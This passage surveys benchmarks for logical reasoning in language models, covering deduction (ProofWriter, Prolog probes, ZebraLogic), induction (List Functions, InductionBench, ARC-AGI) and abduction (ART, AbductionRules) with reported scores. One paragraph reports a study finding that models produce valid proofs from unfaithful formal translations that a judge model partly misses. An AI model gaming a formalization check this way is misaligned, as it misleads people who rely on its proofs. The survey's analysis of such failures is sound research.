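The original versions of these sets are now too easy for many purposes. By 2020, trained networks could answer RuleTaker and ProofWriter questions up to depth 5 almost perfectly. *Prove What You Can* (2026) describes PrOntoQA as nearly solved by strong prompting and uses it only to check that a new method does no harm. The released questions stop at four or five steps, so *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* uses newly generated questions with up to 64 steps.

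In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) wrote questions up to depth 22. They used Prolog, a programming language made of facts and rules, to avoid the ambiguities of English. Each provable statement has only one proof, which needs every line of the program. They paired each provable statement with an unprovable one, made by changing one fact, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

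All eight reasoning models tested did very well on shallow questions, but most scored close to chance beyond depth 10. GPT-5.5 was the best, with high accuracy up to depth 16 and 67% at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 was next best but near chance at depth 22. An ordinary Prolog system solves even the largest questions in half a second.

These questions take more work than their depth suggests, because a rule usually has about two conditions and each needs its own proof. The number of lines therefore grows quickly with depth, and the median text at depth 22 is 62,000 tokens long. To separate the effects of length and depth, Al-Negheimish and colleagues asked four openly available models questions of different depths about the same texts, each about 2,600 tokens long. Average accuracy fell from 86% at depth 0 to 68% at depth 10, so depth made the questions harder. Length did too, since accuracy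 at depth 0 was 99% in the original set, where the texts for those questions were only about 130 tokens long.

Most errors were provable statements that models called unprovable, an answer they gave more often as questions got deeper. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave this answer to 97 of the 100 provable statements and 91 of the 100 unprovable ones. Its 91 correct answers are very weak evidence of deductive ability, since it gave the same answer to nearly every statement. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 unprovable statements at that depth, but only 34 of the summaries of its reasoning correctly identified the missing fact. Some of the others identified a fact as missing when it could be proved from the text.

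Researchers can also make a test harder by marking proofs instead of answers. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) compares GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on both kinds of test. On MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems marked only on final answers, GPT-4.1 scored 88% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91%. On one of the paper's own proof-writing tasks, they scored 35% and 94% respectively. Arkoudas and Batzoglou consider a test obsolete when most models score above 90%, because the scores no longer separate them. A test on which only the best two or three models come close to full marks can still be useful for comparing the others.

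### Puzzles that need search

In the questions so far, a system that applies every rule it can will eventually reach the answer. Other deductive problems require trying an assumption, following its consequences and going back if they lead to a contradiction. The standard example is satisfiability, which asks whether each letter in a set of conditions, such as "A or B" and "not A or C", can be made true or false so that all the conditions hold. With n letters there are 2ⁿ combinations. Any question about what follows from a set of premises can be restated as a satisfiability question, because a conclusion follows exactly when the premises and its denial cannot all be true.

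The answers to randomly generated satisfiability problems are often easy to guess. Almost all of these problems have a solution when there are few conditions per letter, and almost none do when there are many, with a sharp change in between (*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, 2026). A system could therefore score well by counting conditions. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025), which poses such problems in English sentences, singles out the region of the change, where counting helps little because the chance that a problem has a solution is between 35% and 65%.

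Logic grid puzzles have the advantage that the answer is a whole grid, which is very hard to guess. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, generated 1,000 of them. In one small example, Eric, Peter and Arnold live in three houses in a row. One drinks milk, one water and one tea, and their hobbies are photography, cooking and gardening. There are six clues:

- Arnold is not in the first house.
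- Eric drinks milk.
- The photographer is not in the first house.
- The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
- Arnold drinks water.
- The milk drinker is not in the second house.

The milk drinker has a neighbour on the left, so he can't be in the first house, and the last clue rules out the second. So Eric is in the third house and the cook is in the second. Arnold isn't in the first house, so he must be the cook, which leaves Peter in the first house with the tea. The photographer can't be Peter, so he is Eric, and Peter is the gardener.

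With N houses and M attributes, each attribute can be arranged in N! ways, so there are (N!)ᴹ possible grids. The example has (3!)³ = 216. The largest puzzles in the set, with six houses and six attributes, have (6!)⁶, or about 10¹⁷. The puzzle generator starts with a finished grid, lists the true clues about it, and removes clues at random while checking that only one solution remains.

Accuracy fell steeply as the number of possible grids grew. A model had to fill in the whole grid correctly to get credit.

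| Model | Under 10³ grids | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | Over 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7% | 28.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 39.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The larger Llama model did much better than the smaller one on easy puzzles, but both failed on hard ones. The reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, could solve much harder puzzles than either Llama model.

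The number of grids is only a rough measure of difficulty, because a large puzzle can have clues that settle it without backtracking. Lin and colleagues therefore also ran a conventional solver on each puzzle and counted its conflicts, the times it hit a contradiction and had to backtrack. On puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, an early version of o1 wrote about 400 tokens of hidden reasoning per conflict. Above 30 conflicts, the amount of hidden reasoning stopped growing.

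Repeated attempts can replace a systematic search only if one can recognise the right answer. GPT-4o solved 32% of the puzzles in one attempt. With 128 attempts per puzzle, it produced at least one correct answer for 69% of them, but taking the most common entries over 32 attempts raised its score only to 38%. Asking it to check its own answer raised the score to 33%. The small gain from checking is surprising because checking a finished grid against a list of clues is far easier than filling it in.

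Lin and colleagues called the decline a "curse of complexity", but in June 2026 the best result on ZebraLogic's public leaderboard was 91.7%, by a version of o3-mini from January 2025. Larger search problems are still hard for models. *HyperLogic* (2026), from Fudan University and Tencent, includes 100 Chinese puzzles with larger search spaces, and none of the models tested solved more than 16% of them by answering directly. Letting models write and run code raised every model's accuracy by between 17 and 40 points.

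### Handing the problem to a solver

Code helps because computers have reliably solved small logic problems for decades. Some researchers build systems that leave the solving to conventional software. In *Logic-LM* (2023), a language model translates the question into a formal language, and a conventional solver works out the answer. Either the language model or a simple program then turns the result back into English. *LINC* (2023) does the same with first-order logic and a theorem prover. "Kind people are nice" becomes ∀x (Kind(x) → Nice(x)), "Anne is kind" becomes Kind(anne), and the prover derives Nice(anne).

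*From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to logic grid puzzles. A language model translates each clue into a formal instruction, and the solver searches for grids that fit them all. Every puzzle has exactly one solution, so if the solver finds none or several, the translation must contain a mistake and the model has to revise it. Using this method, Devstral Small 2, a fairly small open model, solved 97.9% of the ZebraLogic puzzles.

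The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters improved from 71% to 95% overall with the solver, and from 6.5% to 88.5% on the largest puzzles. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model working alone, because Skaisgiris and colleagues limited its output to 4,096 tokens. The o1 models in Lin and colleagues' tests averaged about 5,000 tokens of hidden reasoning per puzzle. Skaisgiris and colleagues also made 400 larger puzzles, with up to about 10⁴⁶ possible grids. The open model gpt-oss-20b solved 85% of these with the solver. It solved none on its own, because it always reached a higher limit of about 30,000 tokens before answering.

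The solver does all the deduction in such a system, so a correct answer is evidence, though indirect, that the network can translate. A translation that fails to run is obviously wrong, but one that runs can still describe a different problem. If a model translates "Rough people are big" as "Big people are rough", the solver will deduce correctly from the wrong rule, and may still give the right answer to a true-or-false question. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) examined two models on 303 problems and found that they could produce valid proofs from translations unfaithful to the original text. A second language model, used as a judge, caught obvious inventions but missed subtler changes.

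A translation can also go wrong by being too literal. Clark and colleagues gave the example of inferring "My house has a roof" from "Buildings have roofs". Most readers would accept this, but a solver will answer "unknown" unless its input states that houses are buildings. *Know Your Limits* (2026) reports this pattern in legal texts. Language models that drew the conclusions themselves matched the expected answers more often than solvers did, partly because they relied on assumptions the texts did not state. Their higher scores are therefore weaker evidence of strict deduction, although someone who wants a contract explained might prefer their answers.

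Testing a model on the same questions with and without a solver can help locate its errors. If the model fails alone but succeeds with the solver, it can evidently read the clues but has trouble working out their consequences or runs out of space to do so. Qwen3's results on the largest grid puzzles fit this pattern. *LINC* also reports that its method's mistakes differed greatly in kind and frequency from those of models using a chain of thought, which would be expected if translating a problem and solving it are largely separate skills.

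## Induction: finding a rule from examples

Deductive tests supply the rules and ask what follows from them. Most inductive tests supply pairs of inputs and outputs and ask for the function that turns one into the other. Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, give these pairs from List Functions, a set of tasks about lists of numbers that the cognitive scientist Joshua Rule introduced in 2020:

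- [97, 97, 97, 97] → [97, 97, 97]
- [4, 4, 4] → [4, 4]
- [33, 0, 4, 1, 2, 24, 66] → [ ]
- [76, 42, 17, 76, 17] → [76, 17]

Deleting the first appearance of every number produces all four outputs, and so does deleting the last appearance, so the four pairs can't be used to choose between the rules. The rules give different results for [1, 2, 2, 1], which becomes [2, 1] if first appearances are deleted and [1, 2] if last appearances are deleted.

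According to *Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023), List Functions has 250 tasks, each with eight example pairs and eight test pairs. The functions include removing items, duplicating items and sorting the list.

### Why examples never settle the rule

Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many rules. The sequence 2, 4, 8, which could continue with either 16 or 14, can in fact continue with any number. Consider

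f(n) = 2ⁿ + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3).

The product is zero when n is 1, 2 or 3, so f gives 2, 4 and 8 for any c. The next value is 16 + 6c, which is 100 if c = 14. Knowing the fourth number would fix c, but with another term that includes the extra factor (n − 4), the fifth number could again be anything.

Test designers can narrow the possible answers by stating what kind of rule to look for, by giving enough examples to single out one rule of that kind, or by accepting only the simplest rule that fits. *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) does all three. Models must find functions that turn one string of letters into another by replacing or deleting letters. The functions come from three classes that are among the simplest in the formal theory of string functions.

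In the first class, what happens to a letter depends only on that letter and the k − 1 letters before it in the input. Suppose k is 2, the only letters are a and b, and the rule is that a becomes b when it comes right after b. The examples would then include:

- a → a
- b → b
- aa → aa
- ab → ab
- ba → bb
- bb → bb

These are all the strings of one or two letters. No decision depends on more than two neighbouring letters, so they show everything the function can do, and anyone who knows that k is 2 can work out that abba becomes abbb. Without that limit, a rule that changes letters only in two-letter strings would fit the examples equally well.

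In the second class, the function looks back at the letters it has already written instead of at the input. The same rule then gives the same six examples but treats baa differently. A function that looks at the input turns baa into bba, because the last a comes after an a. A function that looks at its own output turns baa into bbb, because by then the middle letter has become b. Hua and colleagues therefore tell the model which class the function belongs to, along with k and the alphabet. (The third class works like the second but from right to left.)

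The class and the examples given to the model together entail the function, so a careful solver could find it by elimination, which is deduction. InductionBench still tests whether a model can find a general rule from particular cases, but without the risk, which Peirce thought essential to induction, that a rule fitting every case seen so far will fail on the next.

### What the string functions show

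Each function in InductionBench has a unique shortest set of rules, which Hua and colleagues compare with the model's rules. They also check whether the model's rules reproduce every example in the question. The table gives results for ten functions of the first class, with k = 4, four letters and three rules per function. The models received twice as many examples as they needed in theory.

| Model | True rules found | Share of its rules that were true | Functions fitting every example |
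|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 73% | 60% | 10% |
| o1-mini | 37% | 22% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 10% | 4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 3% | 0% |

The last column is a strict measure, because one missing or false rule makes the whole function count as a failure. If o3-mini had a 73% chance of finding each rule independently, it would find all three for about 39% of the functions. It reproduced all the examples for only one function in ten, partly because it also wrote false rules. When models failed to find a rule, they usually missed the pattern entirely. The next most common error was writing a rule that was too general, such as one that changes every a after b when the true rule changes only an a after bb.

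An ordinary algorithm can find these functions in a reasonable time, so the task is tractable. Hua and colleagues ask people not to use it when testing models.

Models did worse when given more examples. When Hua and colleagues supplied four or five times as many as necessary, the share of functions that fitted every example fell almost to zero. Repeating the necessary examples to the same length lowered performance much less. The extra examples do not make the test much stricter, because in the first class any rules of the permitted form that reproduce all the short strings also reproduce the longer ones. Hua and colleagues took the drop as a sign that the models' induction was not robust. The models may instead have been able to form rules but lost track when reconciling them with a long list of strings.

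The two best models in the table are reasoning models, which suggests that long chains of thought help. The leaderboard, a harder set with five to eight letters, allows a closer comparison between Llama 3.3 70B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B. DeepSeek made the second model by training the first on long chains of thought from its reasoning model R1. Under a weighting that keeps the hardest functions from dominating, the retrained model found 23% of the true rules and the original found 9%. Under the main weighting, in which functions with k = 4 count most, the retrained model found 4% and the original 7%. Long chains seem to have helped with the easier functions but made little difference, or done slight harm, on the hardest.

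### Three ways to mark an answer

A tester can ask for the output of a new input, for the rule in words, or for the rule as a computer program.

Outputs are the easiest to mark, but a correct output does not show which rule the model used. Deleting the first appearance of each number and deleting the last appearance of each number both turn [5, 5, 9] into [5]. A wrong output doesn't prove that the model has the wrong rule either, since it may have made a mistake in applying the right rule to a long list.

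Asking for several outputs per task gives better evidence. When Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) predict outputs directly, it got 65% of the outputs in List Functions right, but it got every output right in only 40% of the tasks. They thought this gap indicated that some correct outputs came from something other than the intended rule. They may be right, but the gap is weak evidence, because if errors were independent, a system that got 65% of outputs right would get all eight test outputs right in only about 3% of the tasks. GPT-4's correct answers were concentrated in certain tasks, as one would expect if it had found the rule in those tasks and not in others.

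A rule in words shows more of what the model has worked out, but somebody has to judge it. One participant in Qiu and colleagues' study wrote that a number appearing n times should appear n − 1 times in the output. This is true of the four lists at the start of this section, but it doesn't specify the order of the numbers. Most readers will assume an order without noticing and credit the rule for something it leaves out. Requiring an exact match with a stored rule avoids this problem but penalises correct rules that are written differently, unless every rule has a unique shortest form, as in InductionBench.

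When a model writes its rule as a program, no reader has to interpret it. The tester runs the program on new inputs and compares the results with the correct outputs. The inputs must be new because a program could otherwise pass by storing the examples. But a model may find the right rule and write faulty code, so this method tests programming as well as induction.

### Proposing a rule and applying it

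Qiu and colleagues combined the second and third methods to find out which part of an inductive task GPT-4 found difficult:

1. GPT-4 reads the examples and proposes up to five rules.
2. An ordinary program applies each rule to the examples and keeps the rule that gets the most of them right. If the rules are in English, GPT-4 first translates them into Python.
3. GPT-4 sees which examples the best rule got wrong and proposes new rules. This goes on for at most three rounds.

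They tried this on List Functions and three other question sets. In ACRE, the task is to work out which objects set off a machine. MiniSCAN gives 14 examples of invented words and their translations into colours, such as "dax" for red. Some of the words change how others are translated. MiniARC has small grids of coloured squares. The table gives the share of tasks in which every output was right.

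| Question set | GPT-4 predicts outputs directly | GPT-4 proposes rules and a program applies them |
|---|---|---|
| ACRE | 28% | 59% |
| MiniSCAN | 0% | 85% |
| List Functions | 40% | 61% |
| MiniARC | 14% | 15% |

Qiu and colleagues then had GPT-4 apply its own rules in place of the program. Its scores fell on every set, almost to zero on MiniSCAN. So GPT-4 had written rules that were nearly always sufficient to translate the MiniSCAN phrases, but it could not follow them. Qiu and colleagues called language models "phenomenal hypothesis proposers" and "puzzling inductive reasoners".

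The first description is a little generous, because GPT-4 could propose up to 15 rules per task and a program that made no mistakes chose between them. Finding a rule this way takes less insight than finding it in one guess. The second description has stronger evidence, since GPT-4 had the rules available when it failed.

Changing one or two numbers in one of the eight example outputs substantially lowered GPT-4's score on List Functions, even when the instructions warned that some examples might be wrong. People also did worse with a faulty example, but their scores fell less. On MiniSCAN, GPT-4 did worse when the translations were invented words instead of colours, although the grammar was the same. When an example contradicted its rule, GPT-4 tended to keep the rule and add an exception. In one task, it first proposed removing 2 from the list, then revised the rule to remove 6 if the list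 contained a 6 and otherwise remove 2.

*An Incomplete Loop* (2024) compares the rules that models stated with the outputs they predicted from examples. GPT models made somewhat better predictions when they also stated the right rule, but only on the vocabulary-learning task. Scores for predicting outputs and scores for stating rules are therefore poor substitutes for each other, at least for models of that period.

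### Coloured grids

The best-known test of this kind is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1, which the software engineer François Chollet published in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of grids of coloured squares, in which a single rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The system has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30, with ten colours. Chollet published 400 training tasks and 400 evaluation tasks.

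In one task from MiniARC, which limits grids to five by five, a yellow shape falls to the bottom of the grid. If it completes a row, the row disappears, and the remaining squares turn blue. People described this to Qiu and colleagues as dropping an object and deleting a full row, as in Tetris. GPT-4 wrote a list of conditions about the numbers that stood for the colours, such as what to do with a 1 that has a 0 on either side.

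How simple a rule is depends on the ideas a person already has, which complicates the advice to prefer the simplest rule. "Drop the shape and delete full rows" is short for someone who already has the ideas of falling and filling a row, but anyone else would need a very long rule that spells them out square by square. Chollet tried to allow for this by building the tasks from a few basic ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects and counting.

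Wang and colleagues tested whether writing rules as programs would help GPT-4 on 100 of the training tasks. GPT-4 wrote 64 hypotheses in English for each task and condensed them into eight. It then wrote eight programs for each of those eight. The researchers ran the programs on the example grids and gave GPT-4 up to three chances to correct them.

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 predicts the grid directly | 17% |
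| GPT-4 writes 64 programs without hypotheses | 23% |
| GPT-4 writes programs from its condensed hypotheses | 30% |
| A person picks one of GPT-4's hypotheses, and GPT-4 writes programs from it | 33% |
| GPT-4 writes programs from a rule that a person wrote | 45% |

GPT-4 produced a correct rule for 49 of the tasks, but it turned only 33 of these into working programs, even when a person selected the rules. When it answered without writing a program, it solved 19% of the tasks if it first wrote a hypothesis, and no more if it was given a human-written rule. With the same human-written rules, it solved 45% when it could express them as code. This is stronger evidence than MiniSCAN that proposing a rule and applying it are separate difficulties.

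Programs that reproduced all the example grids almost always gave the right answer for the new one. In theory, infinitely many wrong programs also fit the examples, but a short one is very unlikely to reproduce several grids by accident, because a grid of 100 squares with ten colours can take 10¹⁰⁰ forms. A system can also favour short programs without using a language model. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a system with no neural network that searches for the program that best compresses the examples, trading errors against complexity. It solved 13% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to Chollet's set, using 30 seconds of an ordinary processor's time per task.

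Progress on the grids has been fast. A preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks in December 2024. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025, and its designers found in tests that people could solve all its tasks without training. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, also runs competitions in which systems must work offline on limited hardware. The winning system of 2025 solved 24% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks for about 20 cents per task.

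*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's system won with 91.25% in the 2026 results, announced on December 4, and that four teams passed ARC Prize's 85% target. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same score for the hidden tasks. The computing budget was only $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*.

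One of the top systems works much like Wang and colleagues' method. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes several copies of an open language model that write and test programs separately, and a further step that then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices rather than any single one, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement since 2023 comes from better induction in the model itself. A model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, reached 36% on the same leaderboard after training from scratch, which shows that part of the test can be solved by training on tasks of this type.

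### Choosing the examples

In all these tests somebody else has chosen the examples. A scientist can choose what to observe next, and a good choice can save a lot of work. Suppose a hidden cipher turns "a" into "b". It may move every letter one place, or it may move the first letter one place, the second two places and so on. Trying "c" gives "d" under both rules, so it doesn't help to tell them apart. Trying "aaa" does, because the first rule gives "bbb" and the second gives "bcd". If every experiment ruled out half of the remaining candidates, ten would be enough to pick one rule out of 1,024.

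*Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ORACLE, a test with 96 hidden functions of six types, including ciphers, logic circuits, moving objects, algorithms and game opponents with fixed strategies. For a circuit, the model chooses a string of zeros and ones as input and sees the output of every gate. After 10 or 20 turns, it has to predict the outputs for inputs it has not tried. Yin and colleagues regard this process as a cycle of Peirce's three forms of inference, in which the model forms a hypothesis, works out what would test it and revises it afterwards.

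Yin and colleagues tested 19 models, and reasoning models generally did better than the others. The best was OpenAI's o3, from 2025, which came first in five of the six types with 10 turns. Its accuracy was above 70% on most of the easy functions and about 40% on most of the hard ones. They concluded that all the models were poor at planning experiments and adapting them to earlier results. The score doesn't measure these skills directly, since a model can also fail by drawing the wrong conclusion from a well-chosen experiment.

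ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, turns the grid puzzles into experiments of this kind. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, a system plays a game on a 64-by-64 grid without knowing the rules or the aim, and can only act and watch what changes. The score compares the number of actions the system takes on each level with the number people took when they first played the game. A system gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

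People can complete all the games, but the first models barely scored. The best verified result on the hidden games was 0.51% in March. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* covers ARC Prize's analysis of 160 games by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which were both still below 1%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July. Then ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* announced 62.7% in September, at a cost of $26,000 for the whole test, and 99.9% for $19,000 with different software around the same model. By December the best scores were higher again, according to Faisal:

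| Model | Standard software | Software that preserves the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

With the standard software, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other software passes the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. This matters a great deal in a game that takes hundreds of actions, because a model can't use a rule from the first level on the third if it has lost it by then. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for GPT-5.6. Much of the gap between 70% and 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore due to memory, and the low scores from the spring may have understated how well the models of the time could infer rules.

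With the standard software, longer reasoning also raised GPT-6 Astra's score, from 39% at medium reasoning effort to 63% at the maximum. The maximum setting cost less overall because the model needed fewer actions. With the software that preserves the model's reasoning, it scored between 98% and 100% at every setting from medium up, so longer reasoning had little room to raise the score.

### Whether newer models can apply their own rules

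The success of GPT-6 Astra bears on the gap that Qiu and colleagues found between writing down rules and following them. ARC Prize observed that the model turned the games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. A model that could not follow its own rules, like GPT-4 with MiniSCAN, could hardly have played this well. But a model gets more help in a game than in MiniSCAN, because every move shows whether its last prediction was right, and it can correct a misapplied rule before the mistake does much damage.

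Models slightly older than GPT-6 Astra still gained a lot from having a computer apply their rules. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games this way, compared with 13% when ARC Prize tested it on the same games. This comparison overstates the method's benefit, because they reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. The method also gives the model a full record of the game, so the improvement is partly due to memory.

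Small open models benefit too. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the leading entry at the competition's first milestone in June was a small language model that played by writing and running Python. Frieder's system for ARC-AGI-3 keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable code. It scored 76% on the public leaderboard without training on the test games.

ARC-AGI-3 gives one score for exploring, finding the aim, inferring the rules and planning, so it can't show exactly how much of the earlier gap between finding rules and applying them remains. Qiu and colleagues' method would separate the two skills better. It needs only a set of new tasks, the rules a model proposes for them, and two scores, one with a program applying those rules and one with the model applying them.

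## Abduction: finding an explanation for what was observed

Researchers have written three main kinds of abductive question. The system must choose between two explanations of a short story, name a fact missing from a proof, or produce a set of hypotheses that together explain a list of observations. These kinds differ in how much world knowledge they require and in whether a question has only one right answer.

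### Choosing what happened in between

*Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduces ART, a dataset of 20,000 everyday stories and more than 200,000 possible explanations. In its multiple-choice task, αNLI (abductive natural language inference), a system reads two observations and picks the more likely of two sentences that might connect them. In one question, reproduced in *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), the narrator's wife had Martin Luther King Day off, and later the couple had a relaxing evening on the couch. The options are that they spent the day cycling at the lake or that they did not have time to do anything. The expected answer is cycling.

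The reader has to supply all the background knowledge, such as that people often go out on a day off and want to sit down after cycling. A wrong answer can therefore come from missing knowledge as easily as from bad reasoning. The right answer is also a matter of judgement, because the couple could have spent the whole day on chores, had no time for anything enjoyable, and collapsed on the couch. People choose the expected answer 91.4% of the time, so even a system with excellent judgement might not score 100%.

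The best system in 2019 scored 68.9%, where guessing gives 50%. In their April 2026 survey, Salimi and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and the much older GPT-4o on 500 of the questions. Both scored 87.2%, although GPT-5.4 did better on most of their other tests. Most of the remaining errors may be on questions with debatable answers. In the November tests for *AbductionBench*, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 94%, but on only 50 questions, too few to show that it is better than people.

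A system can do well on this task without writing out any reasoning. Jev, made by TypeSafe AI, returns a choice and a probability for each option but no text. It scored 87% on the same 50 questions. But on True Detective, a set of long mystery stories with clues scattered through them, it scored 36%, while the best language model scored 73%.

### Naming the missing fact

A question that states every relevant rule does not require outside knowledge. In ProofWriter's abductive task, Tafjord and colleagues give the system some facts and rules, along with a statement that does not follow from them. The system has to list every fact that, added on its own, would make the statement provable.

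Take the earlier text in which Bob is kind and rough, kind people are nice, anyone nice and green is quiet, and quiet people are smart. It does not follow that Bob is smart. Either of two additions would make it follow:

- Bob is green. He is already nice because he is kind, so he would be quiet and therefore smart.
- Bob is quiet. He would then be smart by the last rule.

Adding "Bob is smart" would work too, but the task excludes the statement itself, which would explain nothing. If no single fact is enough, the correct answer is "None".

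To find the missing facts, a program lists every fact that the vocabulary allows, adds each one to the text separately, and runs a theorem prover to check whether the statement then follows. The correct answer is the set of all facts that pass this check, so each question has only one correct answer even when several facts work. The task tests hypothesis generation but not selection, since models don't have to judge which fact is most plausible.

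Tafjord and colleagues trained the network T5 on this task, and it gave exactly the right set for 93.5% of the questions in their harder test. It found 99% of the facts that complete a one-step proof but only 78% of those that complete a five-step proof. Its accuracy fell as low as 62% on handwritten rules about electrical circuits, which were not in its training data.

Young, Bao and colleagues (2022) designed *AbductionRules* to make systems prefer the simplest explanation instead of listing every possible explanation. Each rule has three conditions, and the program that writes the questions ensures that some animal or person meets exactly two. In one question, the squirrel is quiet, nice and kind, and anything smart, kind and quiet is round. The system reads that the squirrel is round and should answer that it is smart.

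In the hardest version, the program adds other rules with the same conclusion, but using them would require more than one missing fact. The answer is unique if one accepts that an explanation with fewer assumptions is better.

A T5 network trained on animal questions without these extra rules scored 100% on new questions of the same kind but 50% on questions that included the rules. Its training questions could be answered without comparing rules. A network trained with the extra rules scored 100% on questions that included them and 94% on questions that didn't.

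Networks trained only on questions about animals got no questions about people exactly right, partly because they wrote answers such as "The Bob is small". When Young and colleagues accepted answers with such slips, the network trained on the hardest animal questions got 37% of the hardest questions about people right. Another network, trained on the hardest animal questions and the easier questions about people, scored 99.8% on the hardest questions about people. Once it had seen how sentences about people were written, it could apparently answer questions about them using what it had learned about comparing rules from the animal questions.

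### Why the two missing-fact tests give such different scores

In April 2026, Salimi and colleagues gave both tests to general language models without training them on either. The table shows some of their results, with ART for comparison.

| Model | ART, choosing | AbductionRules | ProofWriter, exact set | ProofWriter, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 99.6% | 21.5% | 61.6% |
| GPT-4o | 87.2% | 95.2% | 14.0% | 34.5% |
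| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.0% | 92.4% | 5.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 85.2% | 89.2% | 4.7% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 65.8% | 20.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

GPT-5.4 answered almost all of the AbductionRules questions correctly but failed nearly four fifths of the ProofWriter questions. Salimi and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a ProofWriter question can have several valid answers, and a model gets credit only if it lists all of them and nothing else. For example, if "Bob is green" and "Bob is quiet" are both valid, a model that gives only the first scores zero.

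The F1 score gives credit for partly correct lists. It combines precision, the share of the listed facts that are right, with recall, the share of the right facts that are listed:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Listing only "Bob is green" has a precision of 1 and a recall of ½, so its F1 is 2 × 1 × ½ / 1½, or about 0.67. GPT-5.4's F1 of 61.6% is much higher than its exact score of 21.5%, which supports the suggestion. But its failures were often more serious than this example. If F1 is averaged over questions, the 21.5% that were exactly right contribute 0.215, so the remaining 78.5% must have averaged (0.616 − 0.215) / 0.785, or about 0.51. A model would get about that by listing only one of three correct facts.

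High scores are possible under exact scoring, since T5 got 93.5% under the same rule. But T5 had been trained on thousands of examples showing what counts as an answer. The general models were told to list all single facts that would make the statement provable, but not that the statement itself did not count. A model that included "Bob is smart" would have followed the instructions literally and still lost the mark. It isn't known how often this happened.

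The ProofWriter questions also required longer proofs. Salimi and colleagues used 80 questions at each depth from one to five, so most needed several steps, while an AbductionRules question needs only one rule. The difference between 99.6% and 21.5% reflects the number of answers, the length of the proofs and the wording of the instructions, but these results cannot show how much each contributed.

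### A world of invented concepts

Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, built a test called InAbHyD that combines abduction with induction. Occam's razor is the principle that one should prefer simpler explanations, other things being equal. A program writes each question as follows:

1. It builds a tree of concepts with invented names, in which each concept is a kind of the one above it. Gergits might be a kind of dalpist. Concepts have properties, such as "dalpists are liquid", and members, such as "Jerry is a dalpist". The height of the tree is its number of levels, so a tree of height 1 has only one concept.
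2. It hides some of these statements, which Sun and Saparov call axioms. The hidden axioms are the hypotheses that the system should find.
3. It generates about three observations for each hidden axiom. Each observation follows from the hidden axiom, sometimes with the help of axioms that are still visible.
4. It turns the visible axioms and the observations into English using templates, and GPT-4o rewrites them in more natural language.

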